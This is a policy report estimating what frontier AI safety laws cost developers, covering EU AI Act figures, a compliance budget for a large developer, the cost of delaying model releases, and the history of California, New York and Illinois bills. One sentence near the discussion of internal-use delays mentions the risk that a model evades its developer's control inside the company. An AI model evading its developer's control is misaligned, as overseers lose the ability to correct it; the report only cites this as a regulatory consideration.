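Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" and that governments may systematically underestimate them. The table supports this only for some models and some rules. ChatGPT's figure for the Commerce rule is below the official one, and most of its range for automated decisions is also below the official figure. The models' estimates agreed more for later years, when all three were much higher than California's estimate of the work required.

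Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence, because nobody compared the models' answers with what any company had spent. Rinehart took the idea from a study that used long interviews with 1,052 real people to simulate them with language models, then checked how well the simulations matched those people. But his compliance officers were invented, and the models had no company records to work from.

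Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, repeated the exercise with four models and AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. Estimates of the ten-year cost per company ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million, a 13.4-fold difference. He flagged several calculation errors in the models' answers. In Grok's answer, for example, the wages and shares listed for four kinds of staff give an average of about $80 an hour, but the calculation used $65 to $70. Rinehart calls the results rough and says his economy-wide totals are sure to be too high.

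He had also used language models to estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act, before the legislature weakened it. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly half a year to a year and a half of one employee's time, and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The first-year range is as uncertain as his other estimates, but even its upper end would be a small expense for a company with $500 million in revenue.

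### The 17 percent and €400,000 figures for the EU AI Act

Two numbers recur in debates about the cost of the EU AI Act: up to 17 percent of the cost of developing an AI system, and up to €400,000 for a company. Both derive from a study by Renda and colleagues, which the European Commission ordered before it proposed the act in April 2021. The Brussels think tank CEPS led the work.

The study took one custom-built AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated the annual cost of meeting five requirements. The Commission was then considering these requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or grades students.

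| Requirement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17.22 percent of €170,000. About €11,000 of it pays for 343 hours of work at €32 an hour. The rest pays for a fifth of an employee's time, security tests and some extra data. Some of these inputs are probably too low. Companies told the researchers that €32 an hour was not enough, though the researchers noted that these companies came from richer countries. The total also excludes fees for outside lawyers and consultants.

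But the 17 percent also applies only to a company that does none of the required work already. Most developers test whether their software is accurate, whether or not the law requires it. Once the researchers allowed for existing practice and companies' growing experience, the estimated cost fell to €18,629, or 11 percent of the system's value, by 2025. This adjustment was an educated guess. The researchers assumed existing practice could save a company at most half of the cost, and ranked industries by how intensively they used data.

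In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, published Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which drew on the study. It also put the cost to a small or medium-sized business with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. The €31 billion is 17.22 percent of about €182 billion, the study's higher forecast of all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025, so the calculation treats every AI system in Europe as high-risk.

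CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), written by the same researchers, replied that the study had assumed 10 percent of systems would be high-risk, in line with the Commission's range of 5 to 15 percent. With that assumption and the allowance for existing practice, the study's own tables give between €1.0 billion and €2.4 billion for the same five years. The true share was uncertain, and CEPS acknowledged that other researchers could reasonably choose a different one, but nobody expected it to be 100 percent.

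CEPS also suggested that the €400,000 came from the cost of a quality management system, which is a company's written procedures for checking and documenting its products. The study had estimated that setting one up would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it another €71,400 a year. The highest setup estimate plus one year of maintenance comes to €401,400. That is a real expense for a small firm with no such system, but most of it falls in the first year, and the firm can use the same procedures for later products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended including this cost, while Commission staff called it "misleading" because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures.

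Neither number applies to a frontier developer. The 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI, and legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. The 17 percent also comes from a small system and does not carry over to a large one. A model that cost €1 billion to develop cost as much as about 5,900 of the study's reference systems. If compliance spending and staffing grew in proportion, its developer would spend €172 million a year on compliance and assign nearly 1,200 employees to it.

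Many compliance costs are fixed, so they take up a smaller share of a large developer's spending than of a small one's. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's strict draft article on general-purpose models. For each model, it assumed five additional staff for at least three months, an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the estimated cost was about €0.8 million, or 1.34 percent of the €61 million invested in the model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it was about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of a €2.0 billion investment.

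The Future Society wanted stricter rules than those under negotiation, and some of its choices made the percentages smaller. It compared the compliance cost with the price of buying all the chips, which a developer can reuse for other models, instead of the cost of using them for one training run. It also left out delay. But the main result, that the percentage falls steeply as models become more expensive, would hold even if these assumptions changed a lot.

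The older figures are still cited. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that software will have to take over compliance work because AI systems are becoming too large, complex and changeable for people to check by hand, whatever the cost. They also expect manual compliance to be expensive. Citing the CEPS correction, they report that the AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's total expense, and they add the €400,000 figure in a footnote, for "some types of AI systems". A legislator who reads either number in a briefing on frontier AI should ask what kind of system it refers to.

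### What the Congressional Budget Office measures

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency, mainly estimates how federal bills would affect the government's own budget. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 also requires it to assess whether a bill's total cost to private companies would exceed a threshold in any of the first five years. The threshold rises with inflation and was $214 million in 2026. If a bill affected only five frontier developers, it would cross the threshold if it cost them an average of about $43 million each in any one of those years. A bill that crosses the threshold can still pass, but its opponents can quote the CBO's finding.

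The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) shows how the test works. The bill would impose sanctions and export controls on foreign organizations that copy American AI models without permission. Americans who do business with those organizations would have to monitor and block transactions. CBO expected this requirement to affect few people and found that its cost would be well below the threshold. It published no dollar figure for the private cost but estimated that federal agencies would spend $35 million through 2031.

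H.R. 8283 protects AI developers and gives them no safety duties, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of a safety framework or an audit. It is unclear whether CBO has scored any bill that would impose such duties. CBO must produce an estimate only after a full committee approves a bill, and most bills never get that far.

CBO counted any income or profit that companies would lose because of H.R. 8283, as well as what they would spend. If it treated a frontier AI licensing bill the same way, it would have to include the cost of delayed releases. A single postponed release could then push the bill over the threshold, even if paperwork cost each developer only $1 million.

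State legislatures often have even less information about private costs. California requires a full economic assessment for any agency regulation with an impact above $50 million, so the privacy rules received one, but the requirement does not apply to bills in the legislature. The fiscal analysis of AB 1018 covered the bill's cost to the state itself, which it found might be hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This was partly because of a vague definition, which the State Water Board warned might cover ordinary Excel workbooks.

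### How past forecasts turned out

Economists have compared predicted and actual costs mainly for environmental and workplace safety rules. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson of the research institute Resources for the Future examined 28 rules whose actual costs had been studied. The forecast of the total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. Supporters of regulation often cite this result as evidence that rules tend to cost less than predicted.

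The details are less favorable to that argument. For rules from the two main US agencies in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the economists also compared forecast and actual costs per unit, such as the cost of removing one ton of a pollutant. These forecasts were often accurate, and the rest were too low about as often as they were too high. The forecasts of total cost were too high mostly because the rules brought about less change than the agencies expected. Some companies had already cut their pollution, and others did not fully comply. The agency probably overestimated the benefits in these cases too, so the benefits were no larger relative to the costs than it had forecast. The 28 rules were also not a random sample, since researchers choose which rules to revisit.

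Unit costs were consistently lower than forecast for the rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, and let companies choose how to comply. The best-known American example is the acid rain program, which Congress created in 1990. Power plants needed a permit for every ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted and could buy and sell these permits. Before the law passed, the government forecast a price of several hundred dollars a ton, and some industry forecasts went as high as $1,500. Permits sold for less than $200 in the program's first years and for less than $100 in 1996.

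The forecasters had not foreseen how cheaply plants could comply. Railroad deregulation made low-sulfur coal from the western United States much cheaper to ship, and many plants switched to it instead of installing scrubbers. A permit's price reflects only the cost of removing the last ton, so the total cost may not have fallen in the same proportion. Still, the episode shows how a forecast can go wrong if it assumes one method of compliance when the law allows others. The state laws on frontier AI also leave most methods to the companies, which may find cheaper ones than an estimator would think of.

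The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), by contrast, greatly underestimated the cost of an audit rule for public companies. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess the internal controls that keep its accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to check their assessment. In 2003 the SEC estimated that this would cost an average company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. Financial Executives International, an association of corporate finance officers, surveyed 217 companies in 2005 and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million. Auditors received $1.3 million of this, and the remaining $3.06 million was more than 30 times the SEC's estimate.

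That comparison exaggerates the error somewhat. The surveyed companies had average revenue of about $5 billion, so they were much larger than a typical public company, and the association's members wanted relief from the rule. But this can hardly explain the whole gap. A more important cause was that regulators did not issue the detailed standard for auditors until 2004, after the official forecast. Auditors who feared blame for another Enron then tested and documented far more than the forecast had allowed for. Regulators replaced the standard with a more flexible one in 2007, and costs fell.

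Other errors are simple procedural failures. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates of the time that people and companies spend on federal paperwork. Rinehart reports that 76 of them did not convert the hours into dollars. One agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million, and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours. Many of the estimates relied on one analyst's judgment, and internal reviews did not catch the mistakes. Like the 76 estimates, the Commerce Department's figure of 5,000 hours was not converted into dollars.

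Only a handful of companies meet the thresholds in frontier AI laws, so a miscount of companies cannot distort the total cost as it might have in California. It is harder to measure how much safety work developers would do without a law, because only they know. Developers who oppose a bill have a reason to understate that work, and the bill's sponsors have a reason to overstate it. An estimator who relies on either side without seeing staff records or budgets is likely to repeat that side's bias.

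Independent audits are the compliance cost most likely to be underestimated. Illinois will require them from 2028, and their price will depend on how much evidence auditors want before they sign a report. An audit may take some weeks if the auditor only reads the company's documents and interviews a few employees. An auditor who expects to be blamed if there is a disaster may want to repeat the company's safety tests, which takes specialists and a lot of computing. The text of the law is the same in both cases, so anyone estimating the cost before the first audits has to guess which kind of auditor will be typical.

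## How much would the rules cost the largest AI developers?

A year of reporting and audits would probably cost a company the size of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, less than $50 million, or about seven hours of revenue. A rule requiring permission before release could cost it billions of dollars, almost entirely because the company would have to delay its models. Both figures are rough because no large frontier developer appears to have published audited compliance costs, so any estimate has to combine a few published numbers with assumptions about hours, wages and fees.

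### What Anthropic tells investors

In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a US company must submit before it first sells stock to the public. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes its passages on regulation. Anthropic tells investors that the rules it advocates could "increase our compliance burdens", affect when it develops and releases models, and slow its growth. It adds that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter demands than less transparent competitors face. None of the quoted passages gives a dollar amount. Companies also list almost every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there is weak evidence that a cost is large.

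Anthropic was more positive about disclosure when it endorsed California's law in 2025, writing that sharing safety research and documenting tests "strengthens rather than weakens our work". But a company that already does both has a reason to play down the cost of a rule that would also bind its competitors.

The filings put Anthropic's revenue at $16.956 billion from July to September 2026, or about $184 million a day (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. These quarterly figures are unaudited.

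### A budget for one large developer

This estimate is for a hypothetical developer that releases four to eight frontier models a year and whose staff time costs $150 to $400 an hour. Those figures are close to the market rates that Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants and programmers. The wages in California's official assessment are too low to use here, because AI researchers earn far more than the office staff it covers.

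The low estimate for a safety framework, 400 hours, is only an illustration. It comes from the *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified, AI-generated document that estimates 400 to 600 hours for a similar plan. The high estimate of 2,000 hours allows time for many senior people to debate the text. Incident reporting includes a whistleblower channel and regular summaries for the state. Under California's law, large developers send the results of certain catastrophic-risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months unless they specify another schedule, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

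Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, take much more work. Before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in 2026, the company, two governments and several outside organizations spent "thousands of hours in total" trying to defeat the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The budget therefore assumes 2,000 to 10,000 hours for each model. It also assumes that the tests use computing worth 0.1 to 1 percent of the training cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites estimates that current frontier training programs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If training costs $250 million to $500 million for each model, the computing for tests would cost between $250,000 and $5 million.

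Security is the least certain item in the budget. The state laws don't specify how many people should guard a company's model weights, so the budget uses a range of 10 to 100 full-time employees, each working 2,000 hours a year.

For audits, it uses the schedule in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that two members of the US House released in 2026. Large frontier developers would undergo a first audit within a year and another every six months after that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Unlike auditors in Illinois, these auditors would also judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, which may require what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "deep, secure access to non-public information".

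In the low case, each audit takes 800 hours of the auditor's time at $400 an hour and 400 hours of the company's staff time. In the high case, the auditor spends 10,000 hours at $800 an hour and uses $5 million of computing to repeat the company's tests, and the company's staff spend 5,000 hours helping. These fees are assumptions. For comparison, companies in the finance officers' survey paid their auditors an average of $1.3 million in the first year of the Sarbanes-Oxley audits, which is between the low and high cases.

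| Yearly item | Low assumption | High assumption | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 400 hours | 2,000 hours | $0.06m | $0.8m |
| Model reports | 4 × 200 hours | 8 × 1,000 hours | $0.12m | $3.2m |
| Incident reports, summaries, whistleblower channel | 500 hours | 3,000 hours | $0.08m | $1.2m |
| Outside lawyers | $100,000 | $2 million | $0.1m | $2m |
| Evaluations, staff | 4 × 2,000 hours | 8 × 10,000 hours | $1.2m | $32m |
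| Evaluations, computing | 4 × $250,000 | 8 × $5 million | $1m | $40m |
| Security | 10 employees | 100 employees | $3m | $80m |
| **Reporting only** | | | **$5.6m** | **$159m** |
| Two audits | $380,000 each | $15 million each | $0.8m | $30m |
| **Reporting plus audits** | | | **$6.3m** | **$189m** |
| Applications for permission | 4 × 500 hours | 8 × 5,000 hours | $0.3m | $16m |
| **Permission before release, without delay** | | | **$6.6m** | **$205m** |

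The high total for reporting is 28 times the low one, mostly because of evaluations and security. Writing and filing documents costs at most $7 million, including legal work. A lobbyist who counts the safety work described in the documents could therefore truthfully call the law a $159 million burden, while a sponsor who leaves that work out could just as truthfully call it a few million dollars of paperwork.

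### How much of this the law would add

Leading developers would do most of that safety work anyway. In December 2025, about two weeks before California's law took effect, Anthropic published its plan for complying with it, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports. The plan described how the company evaluated risks from cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control.

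To estimate the additional cost, we assume that the law accounts for 10 to 50 percent of the staff time spent on documents and incident reports, all of the legal fees, and from none (low case) to 10 percent (high case) of the cost of evaluations and security. The additional cost of reporting would then be about $0.1 million to $20 million a year. Two audits would raise this to between $0.9 million and $50 million if the company would not have bought any comparable audit voluntarily.

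Even the high figure, $50 million a year, is less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which is about $68 billion at its third-quarter rate. Three months of that cost, $12.5 million, is 1.3 percent of the operating profit Anthropic made in its second quarter.

The law would add much more to the costs of a company that had neglected safety. A developer that did no serious evaluations and had weak security would have to pay for nearly everything in the table, at least if regulators enforced the law strictly.

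### Fines and lawsuits

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The federal draft would treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so a company that broke one rule for a year could owe $365 million, or two days of Anthropic's revenue. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be about $2 billion for a company that earned revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate for a full year.

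Besides fines, the federal draft would let federal and state attorneys general ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop the violation. An injunction that kept a model off the market for even a few days would probably cost a large developer more than the fine, so even a developer willing to pay the American fines could have a financial reason to comply.

Developers also worry about private lawsuits after an accident. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the damage from an AI catastrophe might exceed what "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover. Most of this legal risk exists without safety laws, because injured people can already sue for negligence. A disclosure law might give plaintiffs more evidence, because they could show a jury that the company had written down a danger before releasing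 the model.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that careful companies would gain from such documents. US courts ask whether a company took reasonable precautions, which can mean doing more than is customary in its industry. In a 1932 case, the court held the owners of a tugboat without a working radio receiver at fault, although few tugboats carried one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer with good records can show that it considered each danger and how it responded. The paper cites research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough risk-management records can reduce a company's liability and help it obtain insurance.

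This argument is plausible for a company whose records show good decisions, but not for one whose records show that managers overruled their safety staff. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because a 1957 federal law caps the liability of American nuclear operators, while AI developers have no such cap. Since the cost of lawsuits could either rise or fall, the budget above includes lawyers' fees but no amount for lawsuits.

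### The cost of waiting

If a company needs permission to release a model, it may lose sales while it waits. For one model, the delay cost is

delay cost = D × m + L,

where D is the number of days by which the rule postpones the release, m is the extra daily profit that the new model would bring, and L is the lasting loss from customers who switch to rivals.

Delaying a new model costs the company only the extra profit that model would have earned, because it can go on selling its older models. Suppose that a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent in the low case and 30 percent in the high case, or by $18 million to $55 million a day. The low case assumes that 11 percent of this revenue would be profit, which matches the company's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The high case assumes 50 percent, because the margin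 on additional sales is probably higher, since Anthropic has to pay its researchers and much of its computing bill whether or not it releases the model. The lost profit is then about $2 million a day in the low case and $28 million a day in the high case.

In the low case, customers wait, so L is zero. In the high case, the company loses 1 percent of a year's revenue for every 30 days of delay, also at a 50 percent margin, which comes to $336 million.

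| Days of delay | Low total | High: lost profit | High: ground lost to rivals | High total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $28m | $392m | $157m | $549m |
| 60 | $120m | $1.68bn | $673m | $2.35bn |
| 90 | $180m | $2.52bn | $1.01bn | $3.53bn |

Under the low assumptions, half a day of delay costs as much as a year of additional reporting and audits. Under the high ones, it takes a little over a day. Even with the high estimate for reporting and audits ($50 million) and the low estimate for delay ($2 million a day), 25 days of delay would cost as much as the year of reporting and audits. So developers may care much more about a clause on timing than about the length of the reports.

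The totals below add the cost of one delayed release a year to the rest of the budget. The delay is 14 days in the low case and 90 days in the high case.

| Level | Total yearly cost | Additional yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | $5.6m–$159m | $0.1m–$20m |
| Reporting plus audits | $6.3m–$189m | $0.9m–$50m |
| Permission before release, including delay | $35m–$3.7bn | $29m–$3.6bn |

The upper end of the last row is about 5 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, and more than three times its second-quarter operating profit. The cost would be higher if the regulator delayed several models a year.

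A rule could make delay much cheaper by starting the review before the planned release date. The delay, D, counts only the days that the rule adds, and developers already spend weeks testing a model before they release it. If a 60-day review began 45 days before the planned release, it would postpone the release by 15 days, and the high estimate would fall from $2.35 billion to under $600 million.

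L also depends on whether rivals have to wait. If every competitor faced the same review, fewer customers could leave for a newer model, and L would shrink. But some competitors would be outside the law's reach. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes a warning in Anthropic's S-1 that strict rules in Western countries could let companies in less regulated regions develop and sell their products faster. The loss depends on how close those companies' models are to the developer's own. If their models are a year behind, a customer has little reason to switch during a 60-day delay.

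A shortage of computing power might also reduce the loss. A company that can already sell all the computing power it has would gain less from a new model, at least until it could get more chips or raise its prices.

### The suspension of June 2026

The export control directive of June 2026 is a case of the US government keeping frontier models off the market, although it was not a safety license. The directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on June 12, the day it arrived. About two weeks later, the government cleared Mythos 5 for wider use (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). By July 1, it had lifted the controls on both models (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

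During the suspension, the cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such orders have a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. Billions would be a high figure for an order of that length. All of Anthropic's products brought in an average of $127 million a day in the second quarter, or $1.8 billion in 14 days, and the order left its other models on sale. A longer order, or one against a product that brought in most of a company's revenue, could cost billions.

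A suspension is worse than a delayed release in one respect, because it affects customers who already use the model. Customers had built Fable 5 into their work when it was suspended without warning, and some may have decided not to depend on a single supplier again. Anthropic has told investors that such restrictions could recur, last longer or cover other models. A licensing system with fixed deadlines might cost developers less than unpredictable suspension orders, if they would otherwise face more such orders.

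### Delays to research

A company can use a model for its own research before anyone else can buy it. Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, according to the S-1, and Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI. A rule that delays only a model's release does not affect this work, but one that delays internal use, such as the waiting period proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, slows development of the next model.

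The setback is shorter than the wait. Suppose that a new model would let researchers do g days of their former work in one day. During a delay of D days they fall behind by D × (g − 1) days of work at the old pace. Once they have the model, they catch up in

D × (1 − 1/g) days.

If the model makes research 25 percent faster (g = 1.25), a 90-day wait sets the company back by 18 days. If it doubles the speed, the setback is 45 days. A 14-day wait sets the company back by about 3 days in the first case and 7 in the second, and a 60-day wait by 12 days and 30.

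If the next model is worth the same extra $2 million to $28 million a day, an 18-day setback costs between $36 million and $504 million. That is much less than a 90-day delay in release would cost, but the setback also postpones every later model. A company that expects AI to greatly speed up its research would therefore fear a limit on internal use more than a delayed release, especially if its rivals could keep working. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is unwilling to slow down alone and wants any such limit to cover the whole industry.

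Whether this cost is justified depends on which risk the law is meant to reduce. Keeping a model from the public makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but doesn't reduce the risk that the model evades its developer's control inside the company. A rule that covers only release would be cheaper because it doesn't address the second risk.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. It calls for a safety framework and a report on each model, both more detailed than those California requires. The 17 percent and €400,000 figures that Marino and Lane repeat are not estimates of the cost of following the code.

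The Future Society's 2023 figure of about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations is closer, although it was based on an early parliamentary draft rather than the final code. At that rate, four to eight models a year would cost between €6 million and €11 million, toward the lower end of the range for reporting in the budget above. Much of that work would also count toward complying with the American laws. A developer that has tested its model and written a report for the EU can adapt the report for California, so complying with the second law should add much less cost than complying with the first.

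### Smaller developers

Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. In the high case, two audits cost $30 million a year. That is 0.04 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 6 percent for a company with $500 million in revenue, which is just enough to bring it close to the threshold. A company that expected to cross the threshold might delay growing or sell itself to a larger rival.

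The federal draft would require no audits below the threshold, and it would exempt companies with revenue of $50 million or less from all its rules for frontier developers. Few small companies could afford to train a frontier model from scratch anyway.

The concern is more serious for the many companies that modify someone else's model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that direct rules for these companies could stifle innovation, because regulation can burden smaller ones disproportionately. They expect regulators will need to make the original developers guard against dangerous modifications. This spares small companies the paperwork, but the original developer may respond by forbidding useful changes along with dangerous ones, a loss to small companies that compliance budgets leave out.

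Waiting for permission could also hurt a small developer more than a large one, which has other models to sell. A startup with a single model would have no revenue from it during a 90-day review but would still have to pay its staff and computing bills.

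## Why did some state bills on frontier AI fail and others pass?

Between 2024 and 2026, three state legislatures passed four bills on catastrophic AI risk, all by comfortable margins. The outcomes then depended on the governors. Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but signed SB 53, by the same senator, exactly a year later. In New York, Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to weaken it. JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires a yearly audit. Legislators in California and New York had proposed such a requirement but dropped it.

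CSIS concludes that the most burdensome approaches failed and that those closest to existing industry practice became law. The texts of the bills support this. But the record doesn't prove that cost determined which bills passed, because the expert advice, the evidence of danger and the companies' own positions also changed during those two years.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as passed (New York) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
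|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100m to train, some fine-tuned versions, computing clusters | Frontier models, with most duties only for developers above $500m in revenue | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100m to train, some cheaper models distilled from them | Same as SB 53, for models with a link to New York | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown capability, incident reports in 72 hours, no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protection | Safety plan, incident reports in 72 hours, no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports in 72 hours, disclosure statement | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports in 72 hours, whistleblower channel |
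| Independent audits | Yes | No | In an early version | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages, punitive damages and injunctions | Attorney general can seek fines | Attorney general could seek fines and injunctions | Attorney general can seek fines and injunctions | Attorney general can seek fines |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
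| Outcome | Veto, September 2024 | Law since September 2025 | Replaced by the amended text | Signature in December 2025, amendments in March 2026 | Law since July 2026 |

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

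The bill also covered companies that rent out large computing clusters, which would have had to check whether a customer planned to use them to train a covered model. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have updated the definition of a covered model and set standards for auditors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

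Wiener softened the bill as it moved through the legislature. In August 2024, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, he replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones and dropped a planned new agency, leaving only the board. He also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had caused harm. Developers no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm and only had to take "reasonable care" to prevent it, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the duty to shut a model down covered only models that a company directly controlled. It therefore didn't extend to copies that other people had downloaded.

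The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. In late August the Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes by more than three to one.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and many technology investors opposed the bill. They worried more about damage to innovation and open-ended legal risk than about the hours it would take to comply. A developer would have had to anticipate what strangers might do with its model, and a court might decide years later that its precautions had been unreasonable. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow progress and drive engineers out of California. According to Fortune (2024), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose AI startup had raised $230 million, wrote that it would harm American innovation.

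Supporters answered that few companies would bear any cost. Wiener stressed that the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one, which exempted most startups. Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that some parts remained "concerning or ambiguous to us" (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in the newsletter thezvi that it mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

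By contrast, experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. The two descriptions fit different parts of the bill. SB 1047's safety plan would have cost about as much as a safety framework under the laws that passed later. But nobody could estimate the cost of the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, because it depended on what a court would consider unreasonable.

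The penalties were also much larger than those in any later law. A developer that spent $500 million on computing to train a model could have owed $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one, and the attorney general could have sought damages on top of that.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) contains three main objections:

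- The bill chose which models to regulate by their training cost and computing power, not by the risks they actually posed. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security".
- It ignored how people used a model. The same strict standards would apply to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.
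- It did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom objected to the bill's scope and to regulating models by size, but not to the cost of compliance. He came closest to a cost objection when he warned that the bill might curtail innovation that benefits the public, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only law might well be justified.

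Addressing his first two objections would change the bill in opposite directions. A law that also covered small but dangerous models would apply to more companies and cost the industry more, while a law limited to risky uses would impose fewer requirements on the largest developers. Neither objection is necessarily the real reason for the veto, since a governor under pressure from the state's most valuable industry may prefer to present a veto as a demand for better protection. Newsom's decision on the next bill offers a way to check whether these objections were his real reasons.

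### What California cut from SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Li, who had opposed the bill, co-led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their June 2025 report, the one by Bommasani and colleagues that questioned fixed computing thresholds, favored public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) sums up the approach: companies, which know the most about their models, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government gets the means to check their claims.

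Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to carry out the report's recommendations. The rewritten bill had no ban on releases, no shutdown requirement and no duties for cloud computing companies. He then narrowed it further to answer its opponents, mostly in amendments made on September 5, 2025, days before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes.

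| Provision | Earlier draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Companies below the revenue line | Similar duties for some | A short report on each frontier model |
| Incidents to report | Some that had not yet caused harm | In several categories, only those that caused harm |
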